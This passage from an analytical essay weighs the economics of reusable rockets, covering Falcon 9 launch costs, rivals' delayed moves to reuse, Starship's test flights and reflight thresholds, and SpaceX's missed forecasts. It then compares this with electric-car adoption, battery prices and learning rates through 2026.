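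The segment's costs, excluding Starship research, were about $1.7 billion in 2025. Spread over all 165 launches, that is $10.5 million each, which would barely pay for the upper stage in the example. Most of the cost of launching Starlink probably falls on SpaceX's Connectivity segment, which runs the network. Spread over the 42 launches that weren't for Starlink, the $1.7 billion comes to about $41 million each, while revenue comes to $97 million. Both figures are too high for a plain satellite launch because they include flights of the Dragon capsule, which carries crew and cargo, but they suggest that outside customers pay SpaceX far more than it spends on them.

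So most of the saving stayed inside the company. At the list price, Starlink's 123 launches would have cost $8.2 billion, or 72% of the Connectivity segment's revenue of $11.4 billion. At the illustrative $26 million a launch, they would have cost $3.2 billion. Accountants would spread either sum over the satellites' working lives, but a network that had to pay the higher one every year would be a much worse business.

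### From $18,500 to $2,700 per kilogram

SpaceX's prospectus also claims, citing NASA, that the first version of Falcon 9 cut the cost of launch in 2010 to about $2,700 per kilogram, 85% below a historical average of $18,500. SpaceX did not refly a booster until 2017, so if the comparison is right, most of the fall came from building an expendable rocket cheaply, although people often credit reuse for numbers like these. The National Research Council committee had already noted in 2012 that the Air Force's planned reusable booster could not compete with the price of an expendable Falcon 9.

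The $2,700 per kilogram matches the 2017 list price of $62 million divided by the 23 t that a Falcon 9 can now lift when SpaceX expends it. The 2010 rocket could not lift that much, since the upgraded version of December 2015 performed about a third better than the one before it. A launch sold at list price with a recovered booster can't carry 23 t either. Spaceflight101 gives a capacity of 15.5 t for a landing at sea, so a customer who filled the rocket at a price of $67 million would pay about $4,300 per kilogram.

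The $18,500 average depends heavily on which rockets it includes and how much each one counts. The Shuttle cost about $54,500 per kilogram with a full load, based on Ragab and colleagues' figure of $1.5 billion a mission. If nine other rockets each cost $14,500 per kilogram, adding the Shuttle would raise the simple average to $18,500. Small rockets, which carry little and cost a lot per kilogram, also raise a simple average. Weighting the average by the mass each rocket launched would give small rockets less influence, and the Shuttle probably more.

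The historical figure is defensible, though, since the Saturn V's $1,000 a pound in 1969 comes to around $15,000 per kilogram in 2018 dollars. Launch did become much cheaper, but measuring what reuse contributed requires comparing a reusable Falcon 9 with an expendable one. On the illustrative figures, that saving per kilogram is closer to a quarter than to 85%. SpaceX also writes that spaceflight "historically cost billions per launch", which fits the Shuttle but not the ordinary satellite launchers that Falcon 9 replaced.

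### Whether the customers existed

The sceptics' other main argument was that there would be too few launches. *再见，猎鹰9号？* (2026), a report from the Chinese financial news agency Cailian Press (财联社), gives the number of Falcon 9 flights in each of the last three years and how many carried Starlink satellites. The table compares these figures with those from years when Starlink did not exist or had barely begun.

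| Year | Falcon 9 flights | For Starlink | For everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| 2017 | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| 2018 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 2019 | 11 | 2 | 9 |
| 2024 | 132 | 89 | 43 |
| 2025 | 165 | 123 | 42 |
| 2026, to 2 December | 125 | 85 | 40 |

Whether the sceptics were wrong depends on how many launches a year reuse needed to be viable. Lionnet and Cuellar (2021) put the threshold at six to nine. SpaceX flew twice that for outside customers in 2017 and 2018, before its first dedicated Starlink launch. Those flights also reached the 15 to 18 that Webb required under his most favourable assumptions. By either standard, SpaceX had enough customers to justify reusing boosters without creating its own demand.

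In 2019, outside customers bought only nine Falcon 9 flights, at the top of Lionnet and Cuellar's range for the threshold. If each booster flew ten times, nine flights a year would have required only about one new booster a year, which was Israël's objection. A company with a smaller market share would have fallen below the threshold. Ariane 5 flew six times in 2015, at the bottom of the range, so Israël had a reasonable case for Europe, though it was a closer call than he suggested.

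Starlink removed the problem. SpaceX launched the first batch of 60 satellites in May 2019, and by 2025 the network accounted for three quarters of Falcon 9's flights. Starlink also kept SpaceX's factory busy enough to avoid the penalty that ULA's index included for an underused factory. SpaceX built about seven new boosters in 2025, roughly as many as it had launched in 2015, but flew more than twenty times as often.

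Starlink's launches reflect real demand, even though SpaceX buys them from itself, because the service is profitable. It had about 10.3 million subscribers by the end of March 2026, and in 2025 the Connectivity segment made an operating profit of $4.4 billion on revenue of $11.4 billion. That revenue was about twice what the world's launch industry earned when Christensen said that free launches would not produce five more satellite television companies. She may well have been right about television, but people wanted broadband from orbit, which they couldn't buy until somebody had launched thousands of satellites.

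Webb had allowed for this possibility in 2016, though Kistler's bankruptcy was a good reason to give it little weight. Unlike Kistler, SpaceX did not have to wait for other companies to raise money and place orders. It still had to build a satellite business far larger than its launch business, and cheap launch alone did not guarantee that it would succeed.

The sceptics look better on outside demand. Outside demand grew sixfold between 2015 and 2024, but some of that was business that other rockets lost, and it has since stayed at around 40 flights a year. Because SpaceX never offered customers a large price cut, the Falcon 9 record is weak evidence about how they respond to lower prices. It doesn't show whether Hertzfeld and his colleagues were right about the elasticity or badly wrong.

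A better test of the demand argument may be starting now. On the day of B1067's record flight, SpaceX launched its last dedicated Falcon 9 Starlink mission from Florida, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *SpaceX ends Falcon 9 Starlink launches from Florida as Starship era begins* (2026). The company is moving that work to Starship. *A vision of the future* (Wall, 2026) reported that November 2026 was the first month without a Falcon 9 Starlink launch since November 2022. Falcon 9 flew six national security missions and one cargo delivery to the space station that month, all for the US government. In November 2025 it flew 13 times, ten of them for Starlink, according to Spaceflight Now's *SpaceX kicks off December with predawn Falcon 9 rocket launch* (2025).

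Deutsche Bank analysts cited by Cailian Press warn that the move to Starship could leave commercial satellite operators short of rockets between 2029 and 2031. Sceptics had worried about the opposite, that there would be too few launches to keep reusable rockets busy. That could still happen to Falcon 9. If outside customers keep buying about 40 flights a year, the 24 boosters in service last August would fly less than twice a year on average, and the factory would have almost no new ones to build.

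## Rivals' change of course and the attempt at full reuse, 2015–2026

European governments approved Ariane 6, the replacement for Ariane 5, in December 2014, and ULA announced Vulcan the following April. Both rockets were expendable, although ULA hoped to add engine recovery later. SpaceX's rivals had made their main design decisions before it first landed a booster in December 2015.

Those decisions were hard to reverse, because landing Vulcan's booster or Ariane 6's core stage upright would have required something close to a new rocket. A Falcon 9 booster has nine fairly small engines, so it can land on just one when it is almost empty. Vulcan's booster has two engines, each producing about 250 t of thrust, several times the empty booster's weight. Ariane 6's core stage has one main engine, burns for more than seven minutes, and is moving far faster at separation than a Falcon 9 booster.

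### Why the incumbents held back

In 2018 Alain Charmeau, who ran the rocket manufacturer ArianeGroup, gave Der Spiegel a blunt version of the low-demand argument against reuse. If Europe had ten guaranteed launches a year and a rocket that could fly ten times, he said, his factory would build one rocket a year, and he could not send his teams home until the next one. Critics took this as an admission that ArianeGroup put jobs before cost. But ULA's index also includes a penalty for an underused factory, and Ariane 6 flew only four times in 2025, fewer than the ten launches in Charmeau's example.

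Jobs did matter to the governments that were paying. ESA gives its member states industrial contracts roughly in proportion to their contributions, so reuse would have reduced the work that some of them were funding. These governments also wanted a European rocket so that they would not depend on another country to launch their satellites. An expendable rocket met that need, and a government can reasonably accept a higher cost per kilogram in return for that independence.

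ULA needed money for a new rocket more urgently than for reuse. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Congress restricted military use of the Atlas V's Russian engine. Boeing and Lockheed Martin approved funding for the replacement, Vulcan, only a quarter at a time. ULA also had little to gain quickly from reuse, because in 2020 the US military chose it for about 60% of the national security launches to be ordered over the next five years. In 2022 Amazon, the kind of anchor tenant Webb had described, ordered 38 launches on Vulcan and 18 on Ariane 6, both expendable rockets, for its planned rival to Starlink.

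### What the delay cost

Vulcan first flew in January 2024, about when ULA had meant to start recovering its engines. By the end of 2025 it had flown three times, and its engines were discarded each time. ULA did make some progress on engine recovery. In November 2022 it and NASA brought back a 6 m wide inflatable heat shield from orbit. The shield was twice as wide as the one tested in 2012, but Vulcan's engines would need one 10 to 12 m wide. ULA also dropped the helicopter from the plan and decided to let the engines float on the heat shield until a ship arrived. Bruno, who had argued for engine recovery for a decade, left in December 2025 to join Blue Origin, which lands whole boosters.

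In April 2025 the Space Force assigned 28 future missions to SpaceX for about $5.9 billion, 19 to ULA for $5.4 billion and seven to Blue Origin for $2.4 billion. ULA's share of military launches had fallen from 60% to 35%. Its average price was about $284 million a mission, compared with SpaceX's $211 million, but the missions differ and much of the gap may have nothing to do with reuse.

Ariane 5 retired in July 2023, a year before the much-delayed Ariane 6 first flew, and Russia had withdrawn its Soyuz rockets in 2022. ESA had to launch its Euclid space telescope on a Falcon 9, and the European Union paid SpaceX to launch some of its Galileo navigation satellites. This is weaker evidence against Europe's choice of an expendable rocket than it looks, because Europe lacked a working rocket of any kind, and a more ambitious reusable design might have been even later. The subsidy for Ariane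 6 is stronger evidence. In November 2023 ESA's members agreed to support the rocket with up to €340 million a year, even though they had chosen its design to make European launches cheaper.

### Rivals that built reusable boosters

France's finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, called Europe's earlier decision a bad strategic choice in December 2021, when he announced a small reusable rocket that was to fly by 2026. ArianeGroup set up a subsidiary, MaiaSpace, to build it. ESA had already hired ArianeGroup to develop Themis, a test booster for vertical landings, and the first one reached its launch pad in northern Sweden in September 2025. Its planned hops resemble those that Grasshopper began in Texas in September 2012. Europe changed course much sooner than Arianespace's Israël, who had not expected to adopt reuse for decades, had predicted, but it was still about thirteen years behind Grasshopper.

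Blue Origin had never doubted reuse, but it moved slowly. In 2016 it announced New Glenn, a large rocket with a reusable booster and an expendable upper stage, and hoped to fly it before 2020. New Glenn first reached orbit in January 2025 but lost its booster on the way down. On the second flight, that November, the booster landed on a ship. Jones, Arredondo and colleagues, in a 2026 study for the Aerospace Corporation, describe Blue Origin's approach as "measure twice, cut once" and note that Bezos provided most of the money. That fits Webb's view that private owners could wait longer for a return than shareholders would. Amazon has also contracted for as many as 27 New Glenn launches.

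Rocket Lab, which flies a small rocket called Electron, publicly changed its mind about reuse. Its founder, Peter Beck, had promised to eat his hat if the company ever reused a rocket, and in a 2021 video he ate part of a hat. Rocket Lab recovered Electron boosters from the sea and flew a used engine in 2023, but it put its main effort into a larger rocket called Neutron. Neutron's booster keeps the fairing attached and carries the upper stage inside it. The upper stage, which Rocket Lab throws away, therefore needs less structure and is lighter and cheaper. Rocket Lab first aimed to launch Neutron in 2024. After a booster tank burst in a test in January 2026, the company moved its target to the end of that year.

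In China, the private company LandSpace launched its Zhuque-3 on 3 December 2025, and a state-owned manufacturer launched the Long March 12A twenty days later. Both rockets reached orbit on their first flights but lost their boosters during the landing attempts. SpaceX's early record suggests that such crashes are weak evidence of whether later attempts will work.

These programmes show that the industry no longer regards booster landing as an engineering gamble. They are much weaker evidence about cost, since a company can copy a successful competitor and still lose money at a low flight rate. Nobody has yet tested Charmeau's objection by running a reusable rocket for years at ten launches a year.

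### SpaceX's own forecasts

The sceptics were not the only people to make poor predictions. The table lists some of SpaceX's, most of them by Musk.

| Made in | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Reuse could make reaching space up to 100 times cheaper | Falcon 9's list price is about a fifth lower in real terms than in 2012 |
| 2014 | Recover a booster in 2014 and refly one in 2015 | December 2015 and March 2017 |
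| 2017 | Refly a booster within 24 hours by the end of 2018 | About nine days at best by March 2025 |
| 2017 | Reuse Falcon 9's upper stage by late 2018 | Dropped in November 2018 |
| September 2019 | Starship in orbit within six months | September 2026 |
| February 2022 | A Starship launch for under $10 million in two or three years | Not achieved |
| November 2024 | Catch a Starship upper stage within about six months, and launch up to 25 times in 2025 | Catch in November 2026, and five launches in 2025 |
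| July 2026 | Catch the upper stage on the next flight, if the data showed no problems | One flight later |

SpaceX landed and reflew boosters, reached orbit with Starship and caught the upper stage, as it had said it would, but late. The delays varied too much for a simple correction. Starship's first orbit took seven years and the first catch took two, against forecasts of six months for each. (The seven years slightly exaggerate the engineering delay, because Starship came close to orbital speed in 2024 and SpaceX deliberately kept the next flights just short of orbit.) Short-range forecasts were more accurate. The conditional prediction of July 2026, quoted in Astronomy's *SpaceX launches Starship test flight ‘lucky number 13’*, was wrong by one flight.

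SpaceX has not carried out its plan to reuse Falcon 9's upper stage. It had shelved the idea once because of the extra weight, and in 2018 Musk dropped it again in favour of Starship. Adding a few years to the planned date would not have corrected the forecast, because the company had changed direction.

The 24-hour turnaround is harder to classify, because SpaceX turned out not to need it. A fleet of 24 boosters can make 165 flights a year if each one flies about every 53 days. With a one-day turnaround, SpaceX could own fewer boosters, but judging by the earlier cost example, that would save little money.

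The price forecasts were wrong about how far prices would fall, and people could have seen this from simple arithmetic. Promoters often say that Starship will eventually launch cargo for $10 per kilogram. With a full load of 150 t, that allows $1.5 million per launch. Musk put the propellant at about $900,000 in 2019, which leaves $600,000 for inspection, repairs, the launch pad, the staff and a share of the rocket. Even if all $600,000 went toward the rocket, a Starship that cost $100 million to build would have to fly 167 times to recover that cost, and no orbital booster has flown more than 37 times.

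### Why the upper stage is harder

Starship consists of a booster called Super Heavy and a 52 m tall upper stage that SpaceX calls the ship. SpaceX intends to recover both by catching them with two mechanical arms on the launch tower, which saves the weight of landing legs.

Starship's upper stage needs a heat shield for re-entry at orbital speed and two sets of engines. Upper-stage engines have wide nozzles that work well in a vacuum but not in thick air, so the ship carries others for landing. This extra equipment greatly reduces the payload. Jones and colleagues give Starship's planned capacity as 150 t when both stages return, 40% less than the 250 t when it is only partly reusable.

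The ship also takes longer to return to the launch site. A Falcon 9 booster is back within minutes, but a ship in orbit must wait until the Earth's rotation brings the site under its path again. It then approaches Texas from the west, over land, where a break-up could drop debris on people. SpaceX could crash Falcon 9 boosters into barges until it learned to land them, but it had to practise with the ship over the ocean and get the first return to Texas right.

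Smith (2026), in *SpaceX Catches a Starship*, counts 133 successful returns from orbit by the Shuttle orbiters. Their tiles needed slow, costly work after every flight. Starship also uses tiles, but losing one is less dangerous because its stainless steel, though heavier than the orbiters' aluminium, tolerates much more heat. SpaceX deliberately removed tiles for several test flights to see what would happen. On the August 2025 flight it also tried a metallic tile, whose oxidation discoloured the ship, according to The Space Review's *Back in the win column*.

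### Fifteen test flights

Starship first flew in April 2023 and broke up before its stages separated. Five of its first fifteen flights failed to meet their main objectives, including three in a row in the first half of 2025.

The booster made faster progress than the ship at first. The tower caught one on the fifth flight, in October 2024, and two more in January and March 2025. SpaceX flew two of those three again. The first reflight came after 131 days, and the booster was lost on its way down. The second came after 221 days and ended in a controlled splashdown. Spaceflight Now's *Starship • Flight 11* reports that SpaceX reused 24 of this booster's 33 engines, so it had replaced the other nine. Both intervals were shorter than the 356 days before the first Falcon 9 reflight, but they don't show that Super Heavy is cheap to refurbish.

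In May 2026 SpaceX introduced a new version of Starship with more powerful engines, and booster recovery got worse. The first two new boosters failed to light enough engines and hit the water at high speed. The third made a controlled splashdown in September. On the same flight, Starship reached orbit for the first time, and its upper stage released 26 Starlink satellites and came down in the Pacific after about three hours.

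The fifteenth flight lifted off on 13 November 2026 and released another 26 satellites. Boyle (2026), in *Baby, She's Back! SpaceX Catches a Starship From Orbit for First Time*, reports that the ship circled the Earth 14 times and settled between the tower's arms 22.5 hours after launch. SpaceX had hoped to catch the booster as well, but according to Boyle, the company said that an alarm in the fuel system had made it divert. Greenwood (2026), in *What Elon Musk’s SpaceX Starship Catch Means for Moon Missions*, adds that the booster's engines had stopped firing too soon, leaving it in the wrong position for a catch. It came down in the Gulf of Mexico, and SpaceX is still looking for the underlying cause.

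SpaceX has now caught both a booster and a ship, but never on the same flight, and it has not caught a booster of the current version. It has never reflown a ship. Greenwood points out that engineers still have to examine the caught ship's heat shield and engines. The ship's condition will be the best evidence yet about the cost of reusing Starship, and it could support either side. The next flight, planned for 16 December at the earliest, will use a new ship and a new booster, so it can test whether SpaceX can repeat the catch, but not reflight.

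SpaceX's tests have also become much cheaper in one respect. None of the first thirteen Starship flights put a working satellite into orbit, so SpaceX bore their whole cost. It spent $3.0 billion on Starship research and development in 2025 alone, compared with the roughly $1 billion that Musk said it had spent on Falcon 9 reuse by 2017. Since September, each launch has delivered Starlink satellites before the ship attempted to return. SpaceX can again practise recovery on rockets that have already completed their missions, as it did with Falcon 9, although a failed return over land would still cost it far more than a crash at sea.

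### How many reflights Starship needs

Jones and colleagues conclude that very large rockets can be economically viable if they reach certain levels of reuse. They illustrate this with three hypothetical scenarios in which both stages of Starship fly ten times and always carry 150 t. They assumed the figure of ten flights rather than calculating it as a threshold for viability.

In the most cautious scenario, a complete rocket costs $100 million to build, and each launch costs a further $35 million for propellant, maintenance and operations. The cost of each launch also includes the rocket's whole remaining value, as insurance against losing it. The first launch therefore costs $135 million, or $900 per kilogram. After ten flights the rocket's value has fallen to zero, so a launch costs only the $35 million, or $233 per kilogram. The other scenarios end at $133 and $67 per kilogram.

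These low figures leave out the cost of building the rocket, so they are not what launching on Starship would cost on average. Counting the rocket once and spreading it over ten flights gives $45 million a launch in the cautious scenario, or $300 per kilogram. The same calculation gives $200 in the second scenario and $100 in the third, which assumes a $50 million rocket. (For that last case the study gives a first-launch cost of $733 per kilogram, which fits a $100 million rocket. A $50 million one would come to $400.)

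The assumption of a full load matters even more. Each of the autumn flights carried 26 satellites weighing about 44 t in total. The table compares that load with a full one under the cautious scenario.

| Flights per rocket | Average cost of launch | Per kilogram with 150 t | Per kilogram with 44 t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $135m | $900 | $3,070 |
| 2 | $85m | $570 | $1,930 |
| 3 | $68m | $460 | $1,550 |
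| 5 | $55m | $370 | $1,250 |
| 10 | $45m | $300 | $1,020 |

In the earlier example, a fully loaded Falcon 9 whose booster flew ten times cost $1,610 per kilogram. A fully loaded Starship would cost less per kilogram even if it flew only once, but one carrying 44 t would have to fly three times to do so. The number of flights Starship needs to be cheaper than Falcon 9 could therefore range from one to several, depending on how much cargo it can carry.

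Recovering the ship as well as the booster saves money only if the ship flies enough times. Suppose each stage accounts for half of the $100 million and the booster flies ten times. If SpaceX discarded the ship every time, a launch would cost $90 million and carry 250 t, or $360 per kilogram. Recovering the ship and flying it three times would raise this to $378, while four flights would lower it to $350 and ten to $300, a saving of 17%. These figures overstate the benefit of reuse, because they include the same maintenance cost for a discarded ship as for a recovered one. When the cargo is light enough to leave room for the landing equipment, as it was in the autumn, recovery displaces no cargo and saves money by the ship's second flight.

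For Starlink, data capacity may be a better measure of a launch than kilograms. Jones and colleagues put the capacity of each new satellite at 1,000 gigabits per second, compared with 96 for the model that Falcon 9 carries. A Starship carrying 26 of the new satellites therefore launches about nine times as much capacity as a Falcon 9 carrying 29 of the old ones. If the Falcon 9 launch costs $26 million, a Starship launch costs less per unit of capacity at any price below about $240 million, even if SpaceX discards the whole rocket. Starship could thus succeed commercially without showing whether full reuse saves money.

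### Filling the rocket

Outside customers buy about 40 Falcon 9 flights a year. Even if every flight carried 17.5 t, the maximum that Jones and colleagues give for a reusable Falcon 9, the total would be 700 t, which five Starships could carry. In practice it would take more Starship launches, many of them partly empty, because the satellites are bound for different orbits at different times.

Jones and colleagues compare two earlier attempts to save money through size. The capacity of container ships grew from about 4,500 standard containers in the 1980s to 24,000, and each increase lowered the cost of moving a container because the cargo was uniform and demand was steady. The Airbus A380, the largest passenger aircraft, failed commercially after airlines moved towards direct flights on smaller planes. Starship looks more like the container ship when it carries Starlink's new satellites,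 which are identical, too large for Falcon 9, and stack flat in a dispenser that releases them one at a time. For other customers, the A380 is the closer comparison, unless they start building heavier satellites or SpaceX's plans for computing in orbit create a new market.

NASA's lunar programme could also need many flights. NASA has hired SpaceX to land astronauts on the Moon with a version of Starship, which has to refuel from tankers in orbit before leaving for the Moon. SpaceX has not yet transferred propellant between two ships in orbit. Greenwood reports estimates ranging from Musk's six to eight tanker launches to the 22 suggested by Charlie Precourt, a member of NASA's safety panel. If Precourt is right, a single landing would take more launches than Starship has made so far. Propellant slowly boils away in orbit, so the tankers have to launch in quick succession. If SpaceX had three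 months to launch all 22 and needed at least 131 days to refly a stage, as it did for its quickest Super Heavy, it would have to build a new booster and a new ship for every launch.

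## The electric-vehicle transition compared

Musk also runs Tesla, the American electric-car company, and people often mention electric cars and reusable boosters together as technologies that experts wrongly dismissed. But sceptics already knew that electric cars worked, because drivers could buy one in the 1890s. They doubted that an electric car could go far enough, at a low enough price, for many people to want one. Nobody had reflown a liquid-fuelled booster after an orbital launch before 2017, so sceptics of reusable boosters could still ask whether the technology would work.

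### From the first electric cars to Tesla

American factories built about 4,200 cars in 1900. Of these, 1,575 were electric, 936 ran on petrol and the rest ran on steam. Electric cars were quiet and needed no hand crank to start, but petrol cars soon beat them on price and range. By 1912 a Ford Model T cost about $650 and an electric roadster about $1,750. That year Cadillac introduced an electric starter, which did away with the crank. Petrol was also easier to find than electricity outside the cities. In January 1914 Henry Ford said he hoped to start making a cheap electric car, with batteries by Thomas Edison, within about a year. He never did, and by the 1930s electric cars had almost vanished from American roads.

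In 1990 California's air-quality regulator tried to bring electric cars back by law. It ordered the seven largest carmakers to make 2% of their sales in the state emission-free in 1998, rising to 10% in 2003. General Motors (GM) had shown an electric prototype in January 1990, and in December 1996 it began leasing a production version, the EV1. With lead-acid batteries, the car went 70 to 100 miles (110 to 160 km) on a charge. Battery experts had meanwhile advised the regulator that better batteries would not be ready in time. The regulator dropped the requirement for the years before 2003 and later weakened the rest. GM built 1,117 EV1s, took them back when the leases ended, and crushed most of them.

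People still argue about why GM gave up on the EV1. The company said that too few drivers wanted the car, but some drivers who had leased one offered to buy it and GM refused. The EV1 is poor evidence about demand, because GM never sold it and leased only small numbers in a few places. It is better evidence about cost, since GM reportedly spent about $1 billion on the programme, or roughly $900,000 per car.

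Tesla, founded in 2003, began with a sports car, the 2008 Roadster. It used thousands of small lithium-ion cells like those in laptops and went 244 miles (393 km) on a charge. The car showed that a battery could provide enough range for most drivers, but at $109,000, very few could afford it.

Executives at larger companies remained doubtful. Takeshi Uchiyamada, then Toyota's vice-chairman, said in 2012 that electric cars did not meet society's needs because of their range, cost and charging time. In 2014 Sergio Marchionne, who ran Fiat Chrysler, asked people not to buy the electric Fiat 500 because the company lost $14,000 on each one, a figure he had no reason to invent. The car's 24 kWh battery would have cost about $35,000 at the average price in 2010 and would cost about $2,500 at the 2026 price.

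Other sceptics thought Tesla would go bankrupt. Musk later said the company had come within weeks of failing in 2018, while it struggled to build its cheaper Model 3. If Tesla had failed, they would have been right about the company, but electric cars would still have had a future. People in China alone bought more than a million of them in 2018.

### Sales in 2025 and 2026

Sales figures for electric cars usually include plug-in hybrids, which have both a rechargeable battery and a petrol engine. The International Energy Agency's *Global EV Outlook 2026* includes them in its count of more than 20 million electric cars sold in 2025, a quarter of all new car sales. About 65% of those electric cars ran on batteries alone, so battery-only cars made up around 16% of new car sales. Cars last a long time, so only about 5% of those on the road were electric.

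Growth in electric-vehicle sales slowed sharply in 2026. Annual sales had risen by about 3.5 million in each of the previous five years. In the first ten months of 2026, sales rose by 5% to 17.5 million, a gain of about 0.8 million, according to AsiaOne's *Global electric vehicle sales return to growth in October* (2026). The IEA's *Electric Car Markets in a Time of Uncertainty* (2026) forecasts growth of around 10% for the year. If the two counts are comparable, reaching that figure would require sales of at least 2.25 million a month in November and December, compared with 2.09 million in October. Year-end sales are often strong, so the forecast may still prove right.

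China explains most of the slowdown. Electric cars made up nearly 55% of new cars there in 2025, but in January 2026 the government halved their exemption from purchase tax and tightened its trade-in subsidies. In October, Chinese sales of electric cars were 12% lower than a year earlier. Retail sales of all passenger cars fell further, by 27%, according to Youd (2026), in *China’s PV retail sales plunge 27% in October*. The electric share has therefore kept rising, and the IEA expects it to pass 60% for the year. Chinese carmakers have responded by exporting more, but more than a million of the electric cars they shipped over 18 months had not yet been recorded as sales abroad, so some may be unsold.

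Europe moved the other way, with electric cars taking 28% of the market in 2025. In October 2026, buyers in the European Union registered 279,799 battery cars, 61% more than a year before. Nedelea (2026), in *EVs Outsold Gas And Diesel Cars Combined In The EU In October*, compares this with 210,147 petrol and diesel cars. The comparison favours battery cars because it leaves out hybrids, which also burn petrol or diesel and were the most popular type. From January to October, hybrids had 36% of the market and battery cars had 23.4%.

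The transition has reversed in the United States. Electric cars had just under 10% of the market in 2025. Congress ended the federal tax credit of up to $7,500 after September, and sales in the last quarter were 45% lower than a year earlier. Sales have since partly recovered. Cox Automotive's *EV Sales in the U.S. Continue to Rise* (2026) reports 262,649 sales in the third quarter of 2026, the most in a year. Tucker (2026), in *EV Sales May Be Starting to Rebound in the U.S*, puts that at 6.5% of new cars, a figure that covers only battery cars.

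Sales figures for a single month can mislead. Compared with a year earlier, North American sales were 44% lower in September 2026 (Lewis, 2026, *Europe's EV sales soar as North America drops 44%*) and 24% higher in October. Much of that swing came from 2025, when Americans rushed to buy in September and stopped once the credit had gone.

### How the battery sets the price gap

The battery is the most expensive part of an electric car. Its price is usually quoted per kilowatt-hour (kWh), enough energy to drive a typical car about 6 km. The research firm BloombergNEF has tracked these prices since 2010. Kothari reports in *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time* that the firm's latest survey found an average of $104 per kWh for packs in battery-electric cars, up 2% from 2025, and $117 for lithium-ion packs of all kinds, up 5%.

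A pack consists of cells, which store the energy, plus a housing, cooling, wiring and control electronics. Joule Post's *Battery Pack Prices 2026 Rise 5% to US$117 per kWh* (2026) gives the average price of a battery-car cell as $78 per kWh. A 60 kWh pack, enough for roughly today's average range of 380 km, costs $6,240 ($104 per kWh), of which the cells account for $4,680.

An electric car needs a battery, a motor and power electronics, but no engine, gearbox, exhaust or fuel tank. If the rest of the car costs the same, the difference in cost between an electric car and a petrol one is:

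G = Q × b + M − E

- G is the extra cost of the electric car.
- Q is the size of the battery in kWh.
- b is the price of the pack per kWh.
- M is the cost of the motor, power electronics and charger.
- E is the cost of the engine, gearbox, exhaust and fuel tank.

If, for illustration, M is $3,000 and E is $7,000, the electric car costs the same as the petrol one when its battery costs $4,000. The table applies this $4,000 threshold to pack prices from different years and places. The 2010 price comes from McKerracher's *New Record Lows for Battery Prices* (2025), and the 2023 price from Energy-Storage.news' *Li-ion battery pack prices fell 8% since last year* (2025).

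| Pack price per kWh | Extra cost, 40 kWh battery | 60 kWh | 80 kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,474 (2010, all packs) | $54,960 | $84,440 | $113,920 |
| $139 (2023, all packs) | $1,560 | $4,340 | $7,120 |
| $145 (2026, North America, all packs) | $1,800 | $4,700 | $7,600 |
| $104 (2026, battery cars worldwide) | $160 | $2,240 | $4,320 |
| $88 (2026, China, all packs) | −$480 | $1,280 | $3,040 |

Analysts often gave $100 per kWh as the battery price at which electric cars would match petrol ones. In this example, which allows about $4,000 for the battery, that is true only of a car with a 40 kWh battery. A 60 kWh battery would have to fall to $67 per kWh, and an 80 kWh battery to $50. A carmaker can therefore close the price gap by fitting a smaller battery, but this shortens the car's range. The IEA reports that small electric cars in China have displaced essentially all their petrol rivals.

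Every $10 cut from the price of cells per kWh takes $600 off the cost of a car with a 60 kWh battery. Lithium iron phosphate cells, which store less energy per kilogram but contain no nickel or cobalt, cost $58 per kWh, according to Joule Post. Using them instead of average cells saves $1,200 on a battery of that size, more than half of the $2,240 gap.

Electric cars also cost less to run. An owner who saves $700 a year on fuel would recover a $2,240 price difference in just over three years. But many households never do that calculation or can't afford the higher purchase price, and the saving rises and falls with the price of oil.

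Some electric cars would be expensive even with a free battery. The average new one in the US sold for $55,842 in September 2026, according to *Used EVs Hit A Record Share Of Overall Used Car Sales* (Kothari, 2026). American electric cars are expensive partly because more than 85% of the models on sale are large cars or SUVs. At the North American price, an 80 kWh pack costs $11,600, about a fifth of the average car's price. Buying the pack at the Chinese price would save $4,560, or 8%. Similarly, reusing a booster can save no more than the booster's share of the launch cost.

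### Why batteries became so cheap

Battery packs cost 93% less in 2025 than in 2010, after inflation. About 17,000 electric cars were on the road in 2010. By the end of 2025 there were roughly 80 million, judging by the IEA's forecast that the fleet will grow more than sixfold, to as many as 510 million, by 2035. If fleet size approximates cumulative production, that total doubled about twelve times in fifteen years, which implies that battery costs fell about 19% with each doubling. This estimate is crude because it ignores scrapped cars and the growth in battery size, but most published estimates for lithium-ion batteries are between 18 and 20%.

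Further savings will come more slowly, even if the learning rate holds. The early doublings of the fleet each took a year or so and brought the pack price down by hundreds of dollars per kWh. The next doubling, to about 160 million cars, would take four years at 20 million cars a year. It would cut the pack price from $104 to about $84 per kWh, saving $1,200 on a 60 kWh battery.

A learning rate describes a trend over many years, and any one year can depart from it. EVXL's *Global EV Battery Prices to Drop 3% in 2026, BloombergNEF Forecasts* (2025) reported BloombergNEF's December 2025 forecast that pack prices would fall by 3% in 2026. They rose by 5% instead, only the second increase since 2010. Power companies bought more batteries than expected to store electricity, materials became more expensive, China raised taxes on batteries, and the US imposed tariffs. BloombergNEF's Evelina Stoikou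 told Kothari that such pressures can move prices in the near term but typically do not change their course over five or ten years. The first increase, in 2022, supports her view because prices fell in each of the next three years.

### Forecasts that were too high and too low

The table compares some of the best-known targets and forecasts with what happened. The figures for OPEC (the oil exporters' organisation), BP and ExxonMobil come from Bloomberg's July 2017 comparison, made after all three had raised their estimates.

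| Made in | Forecast or target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1914 | Henry Ford: start making a cheap electric car within about a year | Never built |
| 1990 | California: 10% of large carmakers' sales emission-free in 2003 | Almost none in 2003; passed 10% in about 2021 |
| 2008 | Barack Obama: a million plug-in cars on US roads by 2015 | About 400,000; reached a million in 2018 |
| 2009 | Carlos Ghosn, Renault-Nissan: 10% of world car sales by 2020 | Under 5%; passed 10% in 2022 |
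| 2009 | Better Place and Renault: 100,000 cars in Israel and Denmark by 2016 | Under 1,500 when Better Place went bankrupt in 2013 |
| 2009 | US National Research Council: batteries about a third cheaper by 2020 | 89% cheaper than in 2010 |
| 2011 | Renault-Nissan: 1.5 million electric cars sold by 2016 | About 425,000 |
| 2013 | A group of governments: 20 million on the road by 2020 | 10 million |
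| 2014 | Tesla: 500,000 cars a year by 2020 | 510,000 built in 2020 |
| 2015 | OPEC: 46 million on the road in 2040 | Passed in 2024 |
| 2016 | BP: about 71 million on the road in 2035 | Passed in about 2025 |
| 2016 | ExxonMobil: 65 million on the road in 2040 | Passed in 2025 |
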